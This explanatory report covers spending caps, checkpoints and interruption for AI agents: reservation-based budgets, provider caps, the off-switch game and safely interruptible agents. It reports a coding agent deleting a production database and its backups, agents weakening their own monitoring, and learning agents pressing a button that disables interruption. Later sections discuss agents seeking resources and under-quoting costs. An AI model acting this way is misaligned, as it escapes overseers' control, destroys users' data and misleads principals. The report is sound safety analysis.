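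Someone who stops an agent in a hurry may not know what it has rented, since the only list may be in a very long log. The program should therefore record each commitment separately from the log before the agent makes it, with its hourly cost and how to cancel it. InfoQ recommends giving each agent workload its own cloud account, mainly so that the company can restrict what the agent may use without affecting other work. This also makes cleanup easier, because everything in the account belongs to that agent. In the overnight repair, a forgotten $3-an-hour server would cost $180 from 7 p.m. Friday to 7 a.m. Monday, twenty times the repair's $9 budget.

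Stopping an agent partway can also leave the work in a worse state than before. If the coding agent is renaming a function that thirty files use and the developer stops it after eighteen, the program may no longer run, so tests that passed at the start of the night would now fail. The accounting agent could have corrected some ledger entries and not others, which might be harder to sort out than the original error.

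Stopping an agent may also discard useful results, as it does when a user stops Anthropic's paid code review early. An agent that has spent six hours comparing suppliers may have its conclusions only in the conversation, not in a file.

Checkpoints reduce these losses. A checkpoint is a saved state that the principal can return to or the agent can resume from. For a coding agent, it should include the files, a summary of what the agent has done and tried, and a list of its outside commitments. A copy of the conversation alone isn't enough, because the agent could resume believing it had finished changes that are no longer in the files. The best time to save is when a change is complete and the tests pass.

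Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means losing more work when somebody stops the agent. If saving takes c minutes and someone halts the agent on average every M minutes, then saving every T minutes wastes about this share of the working time:

```
waste = c/T + T/(2M)
```

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work lost in halts, which come on average halfway between two checkpoints. The total is smallest when T is the square root of 2cM. If a save takes half a minute and halts come every four hours, the agent should save about every fifteen minutes. Each halt then loses about eight minutes of work on average, or a little over a dollar at $9 an hour.

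Checkpoints may also help people stop agents sooner. A developer who suspects that an agent is going in circles has a reason to wait if stopping it would lose three hours of work. If checkpoints limit the loss to fifteen minutes, the developer can stop the agent, look at what it has done and let it continue if nothing is wrong.

But restoring a checkpoint doesn't recall an email or reverse a payment. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample of nearly a million tool calls were irreversible. These are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as writing to customers, while many coding runs have none. If they were spread evenly, a run of 100 actions would have about a 55% chance of including at least one. An agent can hold irreversible actions until the end of a run, leaving emails as drafts and purchases in a basket, so that somebody who stops it halfway can discard them.

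## What does a spending cap stop, and what gets past it?

A spending cap stops the calls an agent tries to make after the limit has taken effect. It doesn't stop a call already under way, or charges the cap doesn't count, such as server rental when the cap covers only model use. For one agent with an up-to-date tally of its spending, the overspend is usually the cost of a single call. It can be far larger when several agents run at once or when cost data arrives late.

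### Overruns in open-source agents

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) has the largest collection of such failures, drawn from the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects, including LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen. Khan searched for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", found 167 candidate reports and kept 110. In 63 of them, a user describes an overrun. The other 47 are mostly maintainers' admissions that a spending control is missing or broken (28) and requests for such a control (14).

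A second person then classified the reports without seeing the original labels. The two agreed closely on each report's type (Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). They agreed only moderately on what caused the overspending (0.44), so the counts below, which cover all 110 reports, are rough.

| Mechanism | Reports | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
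| Retry loop | 27 | The agent repeats a failing step and pays for every attempt |
| Missing cost records | 22 | The program loses or miscounts spending, so a limit has nothing reliable to act on |
| Growing context | 13 | The conversation gets longer and each call costs more |
| No working budget control | 12 | The framework has no overall limit, or has one that doesn't work |
| Sub-agents | 11 | Several agents spend from the same budget at once |

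The remaining 25 involve stored data, images, and settings that the program ignored without warning. In one retry case, a Claude Code user spent $235 in four days while the program repeatedly tried to compact its history. In another project, a component that only monitored the agent sent up to 2 million tokens in a single call. The largest loss, about $2,150, makes up most of the losses recorded in the catalogue.

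Maintainers often fixed these faults within a day or two. Khan found no case in which the fix came before somebody had paid, but a catalogue of reported overruns would be unlikely to include such a case.

The catalogue shows that the same failures recur in independently written software, but not how often they happen, because Khan chose the projects partly for having cost problems and has no count of the runs that went well. A second sample of 20 popular projects, chosen without regard to cost, reduces the selection bias, and Khan found at least one likely case in 12 of them. But only one person read those reports, and a project with a single overrun in a million runs counts the same as one that overspends every day.

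### Four controls

The controls that people use against overruns differ in when they act. Suppose the overnight repair has a $9 budget.

An alert sends the developer a message at $9, and the agent carries on.

A step limit ends the run after a set number of model calls, whatever they cost. A hundred short calls might cost a few cents and a hundred long ones several dollars, so the developer would have to guess how many steps add up to $9.

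A late check adds up the cost after each call and refuses the next one once the total reaches the cap. If the agent has spent $8.95 and its next call costs 20 cents, the run ends at $9.15. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) explains that this method can't prevent the overshoot because the program receives the token count only after the call ends. Blocking later calls is enough when each call is cheap, but it works badly when one step is expensive compared with the cap. *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?* (Bartak, 2026) describes two runs with a one-cent ceiling that stopped only after estimated usage had reached 48 and 40 cents. The company's test protocol had wrongly called this control a reservation.

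A reservation sets aside the money for a call before the program makes it. If the run has spent $8.95 and the next call might cost 20 cents, which could exceed the cap, the program blocks the call and the run ends at $8.95.

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends checking budgets before each call instead of sending alerts afterwards, and putting the check outside the agent's own loop so that manipulated text in a prompt can't make the agent ignore the limit. AWS also favours slowing an agent down near its limit. This doesn't replace a cap, because an agent running at half speed spends half as much before somebody notices, but its total spending still has no upper limit.

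### How a reservation keeps spending under the cap

The procedure is short:

```
reserved = input price  × most input tokens the call could use
         + output price × most output tokens the call may produce

if reserved > money_left:
    refuse the call
money_left = money_left - reserved
make the call
money_left = money_left + (reserved - actual_cost)
```

GPT-5, as noted earlier, costs $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A call with a 40,000-token prompt and an output limit of 8,000 tokens would cost 5 cents for input and up to 8 cents for output, so the program reserves 13 cents. If the model writes only 1,000 tokens, the call costs 6 cents and the other 7 go back into the budget. If only 10 cents had been left, the program would have refused the call, even though 6 cents would have covered it.

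The guarantee follows from two facts. No call costs more than its reservation, and the program never reserves money it doesn't have. Therefore:

```
total actual cost ≤ total reserved ≤ cap
```

Once refunds go back into the budget, the original reservations can add up to more than the cap over a long run. "Total reserved" then has to mean the actual cost of finished calls plus the reservations for calls still under way, a sum that never exceeds the cap.

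Khan lists the assumptions behind this result. The estimate of input tokens must never be too low. For OpenAI's models, Khan counts the bytes in the request, which is usually well above the number of tokens. For Anthropic's, the true count reached 1.88 times this estimate when the request contained complicated tool descriptions, so Khan doubles the estimate. The provider must also charge for no more output than the request allows, and prices must stay the same during the run. The provider must not under-report usage, because the program uses that report to calculate the refund.

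Reasoning models can break the assumption about output. Before answering, they write reasoning that the developer is billed for even if the reply doesn't show it. Khan says this reasoning is 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer and that the output limit doesn't restrict it. If the model in the example also writes 20,000 hidden tokens, they add 20 cents and bring the call to 26 cents, twice its reservation. The guarantee still holds if the provider's output limit includes reasoning. Otherwise the developer has to set a separate limit on reasoning and reserve money for that too. At $15 per million tokens, a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens adds about 1.5 cents to each call's reservation.

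Khan also simulated providers that under-report usage, running 1,000 sessions at each level of under-reporting. When the provider reported half the true cost, 666 sessions passed the cap, and the average excess over all sessions was 14%. When it reported a fifth of the cost, every session passed the cap, by 138% on average. Comparing the tally with the real bill after every three calls reduced the 138% average to 23%. A program can avoid relying on these reports by never taking refunds, but then it uses up its budget much sooner.

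When a connection drops, the program may be unable to tell whether the provider ran the call. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents under fixed permissions and budgets, returns the budget reserved for a call only if it can confirm that the call never started. Otherwise, it charges the full reserved amount unless it has a better measurement of what the call used.

### The controls compared

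Khan rebuilt a retry loop from one of the reported incidents and ran it with a cap of $0.0054, about half a cent. The table shows average spending as a percentage of the cap, over ten runs for each combination. The "callback" is code inside the agent's program that adds up costs, and LiteLLM relays traffic between the program and the model provider.

| Control | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
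| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step limit of 20 (LangGraph) | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| Step limit of 5 (CrewAI) | 80% | 1,395% | No run finished |
| Step limit of 4 (AutoGen) | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Late check (callback) | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| Late check (LiteLLM) | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Reservation | 12% | 0% | 34% |

Under the same four-step limit, spending reached a third of the cap with one model and nine times the cap with another. As expected, the late checks let through the call that crossed the limit and refused the next. Even the 1,395% was only about 7.5 cents, but a step limit would fail the same way with a larger budget.

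Reservation's 0% with Claude Haiku is less impressive than it looks, because the first call's reservation was already larger than the cap, so the program refused every call and the agent did no work. In a fairer test, with Claude Sonnet 4 and a cap of 2 cents, the step limits and late checks each overshot in all 30 runs, and reservation never did. Khan had turned off the models' randomness, so those 30 runs were nearly identical and amount to little more than one observation for each control. Reservation also kept spending within the cap in 160 runs with varying randomness, without refusing any call it should have allowed.

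The estimate mattered more than the software around it. When reservation used a cruder estimate, spending reached 168% of the half-cent cap with Claude Haiku and 153% with Llama. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the better estimate did as well as Khan's package of over a thousand lines.

### What reservation costs

Khan's default estimator reserves 4 to 6 times what a call ends up costing. A version that adjusts to past calls typically reserves about twice the cost. Counting the tokens exactly brings this down to between 1 and 1.1 times, but adds roughly one to two seconds to every call, or several minutes for an agent that makes hundreds of calls.

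Prompt caching widens the gap between the money reserved and the money spent. A coding agent late in a job might send 100,000 tokens, nearly all of them cached. At the GPT-5 prices, the cached input costs just over a cent, but a program that allows for a cache failure has to reserve 12.5 cents.

In Khan's example, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each spends $500 and reserves $3,000. Each refund arrives when the call ends, so the company has much less than $3,000 tied up at any moment and doesn't need that much in its account.

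For a single agent, the main drawback of reservations is that some money can't be used at the end. Khan added reservations to Rig, an agent framework used outside the laboratory, and gave it 40 small tasks and a 5-cent cap. The program completed 22 tasks, refused 18 and spent 4.04 cents. Each completed task cost about 0.18 cents, but the program reserved about a cent for each, so it refused everything once less than a cent remained, leaving about a fifth of the budget unspent.

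The unspent part can't be larger than one reservation, so it matters less as the budget grows. If each call in the overnight repair costs 10 cents and the program reserves 50, the agent could stop with up to 50 cents of the $9 left. For most coding jobs, that is probably worse than going 10 cents over with a late check, because both amounts are small and the late check lets the agent keep working. Reservation makes more sense for a purchase or a large database query, where one step could cost more than the whole budget.

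### Several agents spending one budget

A late check limits the excess to one call only if calls run one at a time. Suppose ten sub-agents share a budget with $5 left, and each wants to make a $2 call. All ten check the balance, see $5, and go ahead. By the time the first cost is recorded, they have committed $20.

The error is easy to write and hard to notice:

```
if money_left >= 2.00:          # all ten read $5.00 here
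    cost = call_model()         # this takes a while
    money_left = money_left - cost
```

The usual repair is a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and make a reservation:

```
with lock:
    if money_left < 2.00:
        refuse the call
    money_left = money_left - 2.00
cost = call_model()
with lock:
    money_left = money_left + (2.00 - cost)
```

The first sub-agent's call leaves $3 and the second's leaves $1, so the other eight are refused and total spending is $4. The parent agent could also divide the money beforehand. Two sub-agents given $2.50 each could both make the call, but an equal split among all ten would give each 50 cents, which is too little for any of them to make it.

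Khan tested this race with three sub-agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, running each arrangement 30 times. Each call cost $0.00023, and the program reserved $0.00031 for it.

| Budget | Arrangement | Calls allowed | Total spent | Runs over budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.0006 | Shared, no lock | 3 of 3 | $0.00069 | 30 of 30 |
| $0.0006 | Shared, with lock | 1 of 3 | $0.00023 | 0 of 30 |
| $0.0006 | Divided equally | 0 of 3 | $0 | 0 of 30 |
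| $0.0010 | Divided equally | 3 of 3 | $0.00069 | 0 of 30 |

The smaller budget had room for two calls but not two reservations, so the lock allowed only one call. A second could have gone ahead if the refused sub-agents had waited for the first refund instead of giving up. The equal division was safe but useless until Khan raised the budget. These runs were nearly identical, so they demonstrate how the race works but don't measure how often it happens in practice.

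Khan's main technical proposal is to write budgets in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can forbid copying a value or using it after giving it away. A program that hands the same budget to two sub-agents then fails to compile. A correct lock gives the same protection while the agents run, but with Rust a programmer can't leave the protection out by accident.

A shared budget can also be divided unfairly. In Khan's trial with four sub-agents in Rig, total spending stayed under the cap, but the sub-agents got 11, 6, 4 and 2 calls because the program served requests in the order they arrived. A quick sub-agent with an unimportant task could use up the money that a slower one needed.

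Dividing a budget among sub-agents can also go wrong. An earlier version of *Concordat*, the framework in which a sub-agent's budget comes out of its parent's, accepted negative amounts, so giving a sub-agent minus $5 added $5 to the parent's budget. That version also let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out. A short test with a negative amount and an empty budget would have revealed both faults, which the developers have since fixed.

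One developer in the forum thread *How are you enforcing hard spending limits on agents in production?* describes avoiding most of these problems by calculating the worst-case cost before the run. The program adds up the cost of the planned actions, counting any step that repeats over a list once for each item. The run starts only if the total fits under the ceiling. If the program can't put a limit on the cost, a person has to decide. The developer prefers this to stopping midway because a cap may stop the run after a payment but before the step that records it. The method suits agents with a fixed plan. A coding agent that chooses its next step from the last test result would nearly always need a person to decide.

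### What providers will stop

Model companies and cloud providers can also enforce a cap by refusing requests on their own servers, where a faulty agent can't skip the check. These caps usually cover a whole project's use for a month, so they work as an outer limit around each job's budget.

The wording of these limits needs careful reading because it has changed. In May 2024, Simon Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI tools, welcomed a new monthly cap on OpenAI projects that rejected requests beyond the limit. OpenAI's documentation later described the monthly budget as a soft threshold, as a user quotes in *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*. In *Project limits not being respected*, another customer, who had relied on the old behaviour for dozens of projects, reports setting a $1 budget on a test project and finding that calls continued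 after the warning email. OpenAI now offers a hard limit again, but the customer has to switch it on. A $1 test like this can show what a provider's limit does.

As of the end of 2026, the main documents on spending caps are OpenAI's *Spend limits*, Anthropic's *Rate limits*, Google's *Billing* for its Gemini models, and Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*. AWS is releasing spending limits to a small number of customers first.

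| Provider | What a customer can cap | What happens at the cap | What can get past |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | An organisation or a project | Requests return an error | A small amount while the limit takes effect |
| Anthropic | An organisation or a workspace | Requests return an error | Some hosted-agent use, if the cap is only on the default workspace |
| Google, Gemini models | A project | Requests return an error | About ten minutes of use, batch jobs and agent sessions |
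| Google Cloud | One service in one project | New use of the service pauses | Requests under way, standing resources and late-reported costs |
| AWS | A project | All the project's resources stop | Tax, which the limit doesn't include |

Google's spending caps on Gemini projects have a delay of about ten minutes, and users pay for whatever they spend in that time, according to Stephen and Babar (2026) in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. Ten minutes cost $1.50 for the overnight repair, which ran at $9 an hour, and about $8,300 for the runaway accounting agent. Google Cloud advises setting the cap slightly below the true limit, but a better margin is the delay multiplied by the fastest rate at which the agents could spend.

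Rate limits do little to restrict that speed. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, Claude Opus 5.5 can process up to 2 million uncached input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, an agent running at those limits could spend $20 a minute and reach the tier's $500 monthly cap in 25 minutes.

A spending limit on the default workspace of an Anthropic account may not count or stop sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents, although the organisation's limit does cover them. Someone who sets only the workspace limit may therefore cap their own programs and leave the agents running.

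Google Cloud's caps cover four services, two for AI models and two for running programs on demand. They don't cover ordinary rented servers, so they wouldn't stop an agent that keeps renting more, as the DN42 agent did on AWS. Nambi (2026) says in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* that the caps act within minutes and delete nothing. But if a customer lifts a cap manually, it won't act again that month unless the customer also raises the amount. An engineer who lifts a cap to get a service working could leave that service uncapped for weeks.

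AWS's limits are stricter and riskier. When a project reaches its limit, AWS stops everything in it, including rented machines, and deletes its data if the customer does nothing for 90 days. About four days before AWS expects the project to reach its limit, an optional control pauses whatever costs most. One kind of reserved model capacity can't be paused, so AWS deletes it, along with the weights of any custom model the customer has trained. Storing data costs money, so a cap that stops every charge eventually has to delete data.

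Prepaid credit can limit an agent's spending, but the agent may still spend more than the balance. When a Google account's prepaid balance reaches zero, every key in every project linked to that account stops working, though Google says the balance can still go negative because of delays in its billing system. *[CRITICAL BILLING BUG] $563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account* (2026), a single OpenAI customer's report, describes a much larger failure, in which an automated agent kept spending after the credit had run out. Google also lets customers limit how much automatic refills may charge in a month, which would have capped the refills to Jenkins's wallet over the weekend.

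A company can enforce its own spending cap with a relay between its staff and the model provider. Anthropic supplies one that adds up each developer's estimated costs after every response and refuses further requests once the developer has passed the cap. If its database fails, the relay allows requests by default so that the fault doesn't stop everybody's work, but a company can reverse that setting. A cap on a group applies to each member separately, so a limit of $100 a day for a group of fifty contractors permits $5,000 a day in total.

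None of the model companies' caps counts what an agent buys elsewhere, such as stock for a warehouse.

### Should caps be on by default?

Willison (2026) argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that services that charge by use should, by default, cut customers off at a set amount. Coding agents make it easy to start things that cost money, often for people who have never run a paid service. A warning email doesn't help someone who is asleep when it arrives. Willison would let customers remove the cap by ticking a clearly worded box that makes them responsible for the charges.

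The main objection to a cap is that it can take down a working service. A shop's busiest day may produce a bill much like a runaway agent's, and a cap would close the shop when it was earning most. OpenAI warns that its hard limits can interrupt live traffic. AWS designed its limits for experiments and learning, and they suit live services only where a brief pause is acceptable. Google customers have objected to the monthly ceilings it imposes. Donald, in *Why "[Billing Update] Gemini API usage tier updates and billing caps*, asks why Google can't "just charge us and let us pay".

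Caps can also block a customer by mistake. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Gemini user reports that their requests were refused for about fifteen hours, though they had used less than half of their allowance. Attackers who can make a service spend money could also use up its cap on purpose, causing an outage instead of a large bill.

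Willison replies that most businesses and individuals would prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more. That is a guess, and the better choice depends on what an outage costs. Suppose a runaway bill of $10,000 comes once in twenty years, an average of $500 a year, and a cap wrongly shuts down the service one night a year. A shop that loses $2,000 in sales that night is better off without the cap, while a hobbyist who loses nothing is better off with it. The once-in-twenty-years figure is an assumption without evidence, because Khan's catalogue can't be used to estimate how common runaway bills are.

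Willison's proposal still seems right for new accounts, because a beginner may not know the risk exists until the bill arrives, whereas a shop that depends on a service has a reason to read the settings and tick the box.

Something like this default already exists for model use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all give most customers a monthly spending limit that rises with their history of use or payment. But the limit can be far higher than a beginner expects to pay, and it doesn't cover rented servers. Google Cloud and AWS customers still have to set a cap themselves.

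Giving the agent and the live service separate caps removes much of the conflict. A company can put its agents in one project with a hard limit and its customer-facing service in another with alerts and a much higher limit. With OpenAI, a project's limit stops only requests billed to that project, so a runaway agent would lose access while the service kept running. The separation fails if both draw on one prepaid Google balance, because an agent that empties it also stops the service.

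Reaching a cap can also lead to a request for a higher limit instead of ending the work. Anthropic's *Spend Limits API* lets members of a business account make such a request, and an administrator then reviews it.

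## Does limiting or approving spending prevent harm?

Limiting or approving spending prevents harm that grows with the bill, such as the charges from a loop of paid calls. It does little to stop an agent from deleting a database or leaking a file, because those actions cost almost nothing.

### Cheap actions and expensive ones

In April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, said the agent wiped the database and its backups in a single call to the cloud provider, Railway (Computing, *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*). The outage lasted 30 hours. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Railway's system required no confirmation and that the backups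 were on the same storage volume as the live data. PocketOS eventually recovered the data, according to techyes' *Pocketos maker says an ai agent deleted our production database* (2026), which cautions that some details come from the chatbot's own account.

The call that deleted the database probably cost less than a cent, so it would have passed any price threshold and fitted within any budget. By contrast, much of the harm from the accounting agent that ran up about $50,000 was the bill itself. Its calls cost about $3.30 each, so a $9 cap that reserved money before each call would have stopped it after two.

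The table applies that cap to four actions. The price of the large query is invented.

| Action | Cost | Main harm | Effect of a $9 cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrying a failing paid call 15,000 times | About $50,000 | The bill | Stops it after two calls |
| Reading a huge table once | $50 | The bill | Blocks it |
| Deleting a database and its backups | Under a cent | Lost data and an outage | None |
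| Sending a customer list to a stranger | Under a cent | A leak that nobody can undo | None |

Approving an amount of money is therefore different from approving an action. *AI Agent Approval Workflow*, a page from Aident AI, which sells tools for agents, recommends asking for the two approvals separately. When the company checked two operations on an online database, its system rated listing records at risk level 1 and creating a record at level 3. Both were free, so a price check would have treated them alike. In Aident's system, approval to spend doesn't authorise a risky action, and neither approval should carry over if the agent changes the request after review.

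When an agent makes purchases, approving the amount comes closer to approving the action, because the money is much of what the principal can lose. But a principal who approves $50,000 for stock still hasn't decided which goods to order or whether the supplier must accept returns.

### How far a budget limits scale

A budget limits how many paid actions an agent can take, so it may also limit the total harm:

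```
worst harm = (budget / cost per action) × worst harm per action
```

Suppose each action costs 10 cents, so a $9 budget pays for 90 actions. If the worst action is a wrong reply to a customer that costs $5 to fix, the total harm can't exceed $450, and halving the budget halves that maximum. If a single action can destroy data worth $100,000, halving the budget does very little to prevent that loss, because the agent can still take 45 actions and any one of them could destroy the data.

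A budget is also a poor limit when one step can do many things. An agent that spends a cent writing each email can send 900 for $9, but one that writes a short script can send the same message to 200,000 people for the price of a model call or two, if the mail service charges nothing extra. A principal who is worried about mass email should limit the number of emails. A dollar limit also loosens as prices fall. If token prices halve, the same $9 buys twice as many actions, even though nobody decided to allow more.

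Budgets work better against harm that requires continued spending, such as flooding a website with traffic from rented machines. With less money, the agent can rent fewer machines and send less traffic.

A tight budget can make harm more likely if the safe way to do a job costs more. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested simple learning agents on small puzzles, including one that shows this. The agent loses a point for every step and gains 50 for reaching a goal, but a box is in the way. The shorter route pushes the box into a position from which the agent can't move it back. On a longer route, the agent can still move it back. Two standard learning algorithms learned to ignore whether the move was reversible, because the score they saw counted only steps and the goal. A coding agent trying to save money might similarly skip a backup before changing a database.

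### Drexler's bounded tasks

Eric Drexler, who has written about advanced AI at Oxford, makes a broader case for budgets in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that people can get the benefits of very capable AI from many services that each perform a bounded task, without building a single agent that pursues open-ended goals. He says conventional objectives have limits on their purpose, scope of action, allocated resources and permissible side effects.

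A spending cap limits only the resources an agent uses, not its purpose, scope or permitted side effects. For the overnight repair, the purpose would be to make forty tests pass, the scope would be one project folder, and the permitted side effects would exclude deleting data. The PocketOS agent probably stayed within a reasonable budget but acted far outside a reasonable scope.

A later post, Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, describes how such a system would work. Given a goal, AI models generate several alternative plans, and other models criticise and compare them to help people choose one. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a set time and budget, while monitors check the results and prompt changes to the plan. In his example of travel planning, the bounded task is making the reservations. Drexler divides up the work without assuming that each part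 is less intelligent, so a highly capable model could fill any of these roles.

This differs from ordinary estimate-then-approve because the principal compares several proposals instead of accepting or rejecting one. The developer might see a $4 plan to fix the 28 easiest tests, a $9 plan to fix all 40, and a $7 plan that also fixes all 40 but deletes and rebuilds the test database. By comparing them, the developer would see that the $7 plan is cheaper than the $9 plan because it takes a risk. A developer who saw only the $7 quote might think it was just a good price.

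In his 2019 report, Drexler predicts that people will hand over fast tactical decisions to AI, such as those in financial trading, where waiting for a person would be costly. He expects people to keep strategic decisions, because there is time to choose and mistakes are more serious. That would favour approving a plan at the start over approving each step.

A commenter on the post replied that nothing seems to stop a developer from giving a single agent the same time and budget limits. That is correct, as the overnight repair shows. The more distinctive part of Drexler's proposal is that the system proposing the work doesn't also judge it or carry it out. This should help with estimates, because a separate critic could challenge one that is too low, although a critic that makes the same mistakes as the planner would miss the error.

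Another commenter worried that a system of many parts would still face "immense optimization pressure for getting a larger budget", even if each part behaved reasonably. Someone replied that a model's deceptions leave a record and that people stop using a model they catch deceiving them. This gives some protection if people check the records. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher quoted in *Open Thread 208*, expects the most capable systems to be unified rather than modular. If he is right, developers would have to rely more on the limits they place on a single agent.

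A capable agent might not stay within its limits. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky accepts that a limited task may need only limited powers. But more resources help with almost any goal, so a designer would have to prevent an agent from seeking them in any part of its work. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* considers an enchanted broomstick that has to fill a cauldron. Although the job is finite, some process inside the broomstick's mind might try to improve its memory efficiency "as far as possible".

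These arguments are about agents more powerful than a coding assistant, but the concern is not purely hypothetical. OpenAI reported in 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. *Bounded AI might be viable* therefore examines whether developers can limit and interrupt a system's impact even if the system schemes against them.

A spending cap enforced on the provider's servers partly meets this standard for money, but it covers only the account it is set on. The PocketOS agent used a token it had found, and an agent that finds a token for another account could spend money from that account.

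### An agent that waits for an answer

The proposals so far assume that an agent will accept a refusal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when it would have a reason to. In the paper's model, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure how much a certain action is worth to them, which the person does know. The robot can take the action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

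Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20. The robot's options have these average values:

```
act at once:  0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
switch off:                             0
ask and wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0     =  6
```

Asking is best because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The robot gains from keeping its off switch because the person's decision gives it information it lacks. If a coin flip replaced that decision, the robot would get no such information, asking would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

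Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered people who make mistakes, but only mistakes that become rarer as the stakes rise. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed for any pattern of mistakes. If the person decides correctly with probability r, whether the action is good or bad, then:

```
value of asking = 0.6 × r × 10 + 0.4 × (1 − r) × (−20)
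                = 14r − 8
```

| How often the person is right | Value of asking |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 6 |
| 90% | 4.6 |
| 80% | 3.2 |
| 70% | 1.8 |
| About 57% | 0 |
| 50% | −1 |

Each additional ten percentage points of error costs 1.4. Below about 57%, the robot does better by switching itself off than by asking.

People may be much better at recognising good actions than bad ones, so a single accuracy figure can be misleading. If someone approves every good action but also approves 86% of the bad ones, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, asking is worth 6 − 0.86 × 8, or about −0.9, which is only slightly better than acting without asking and worse than doing nothing. This example is pessimistic because it assumes a 40% chance of a bad action, while most of an agent's requests are harmless.

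The robot's confidence also affects whether it should ask first. If it is certain that the action is worth 10 and thinks the person is right 90% of the time, it expects 10 from acting and 9 from asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a fully certain robot should defer only to a person who never makes a mistake. Agents that overestimate their chance of success would therefore have too little reason to wait for approval.

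Deferring would sometimes be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also find that making a robot less certain than the evidence warrants reduces its usefulness, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

The off switch in this game works more like an approval gate than an interruption, because the robot announces what it wants to do and waits, so the person can refuse before any harm occurs. An agent that runs until interrupted has already started acting when the person steps in. If the person can stop a bad action only after half the damage, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 instead of 6, even with perfect judgment. If all the damage happens before the person can react, as it did in nine seconds at PocketOS, the expected value falls to −2, the same as with no oversight.

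So the model supports requiring approval before quick, irreversible actions more clearly than it supports letting an agent run until someone stops it. But it covers only one decision and assumes that the agent's goal is to do what is best for the person.

### How an agent could learn to avoid being stopped

An agent that learns from interruptions may also change its behavior to avoid them. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore yields an average reward of 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner considers the outdoor work more important.

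The person interrupted the robot only to keep it dry, but the interruptions changed what it learned about the job. In another setting, the robot might learn to disable its stop button.

In Orseau and Armstrong's remedy, the designer treats an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's actions, so that it doesn't look like part of the task. The robot also needs a learning rule that the override doesn't affect. Their paper compares two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to, but they assume different things about what the robot will do next.

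Q-learning assumes that the robot will take the best available action next. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes, including any that a person forces on it. Ignoring later rewards, the two rules value going outside like this:

```
Q-learning: best next action            = 1
Sarsa:      average of actual actions   = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
```

With Q-learning, going outside is still better than the 0.6 from sorting boxes, however often the person steps in, but with Sarsa, staying inside looks better. A small change makes Sarsa safe: updating its estimate with an action the robot would have chosen instead of the one the person forced. The proofs also require the robot to explore every situation often enough, so the person can't interrupt constantly from the beginning.

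Leike and colleagues found this difference in practice. In another of their puzzles, an interruption stops the agent half the time at a square it must cross, but the agent can take a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. An algorithm called A2C, which learns from its own behaviour as Sarsa does, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, didn't, but it needed a small programming change to get this result, so that it learned from the action it was forced to take and not the one it had tried to take.

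It is unclear how much of this applies to language-model agents. Developers commonly train them with policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded behaviour more likely. Leike and colleagues say these methods aren't safely interruptible unless modified, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be made so.

Stopping a coding agent doesn't usually change the model, because it isn't being trained while it works. But if the provider later trains on interrupted runs and scores them as failures, a future model could learn to avoid whatever makes people stop it. It might do this by working better or by showing less of what it is doing.

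A known spending cap is slightly different because the agent can anticipate it. Orseau and Armstrong raise this as a topic for future work, with the example of a robot that someone switches off every night at 2 a.m. The robot shouldn't resist, but it should finish or secure its current task beforehand. They think this may need a completely different solution, because the robot has to take the interruption into account instead of acting as if it will never happen. Similarly, a coding agent with 50 cents left should save its work without trying to get around the limit.

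### Reasons to quote low

In the off-switch game, the robot has no interests that conflict with the person's. Training that rewards finished jobs may give an agent something like a conflicting interest, because it strengthens any habit, even a misleading one, that leads to more finished jobs.

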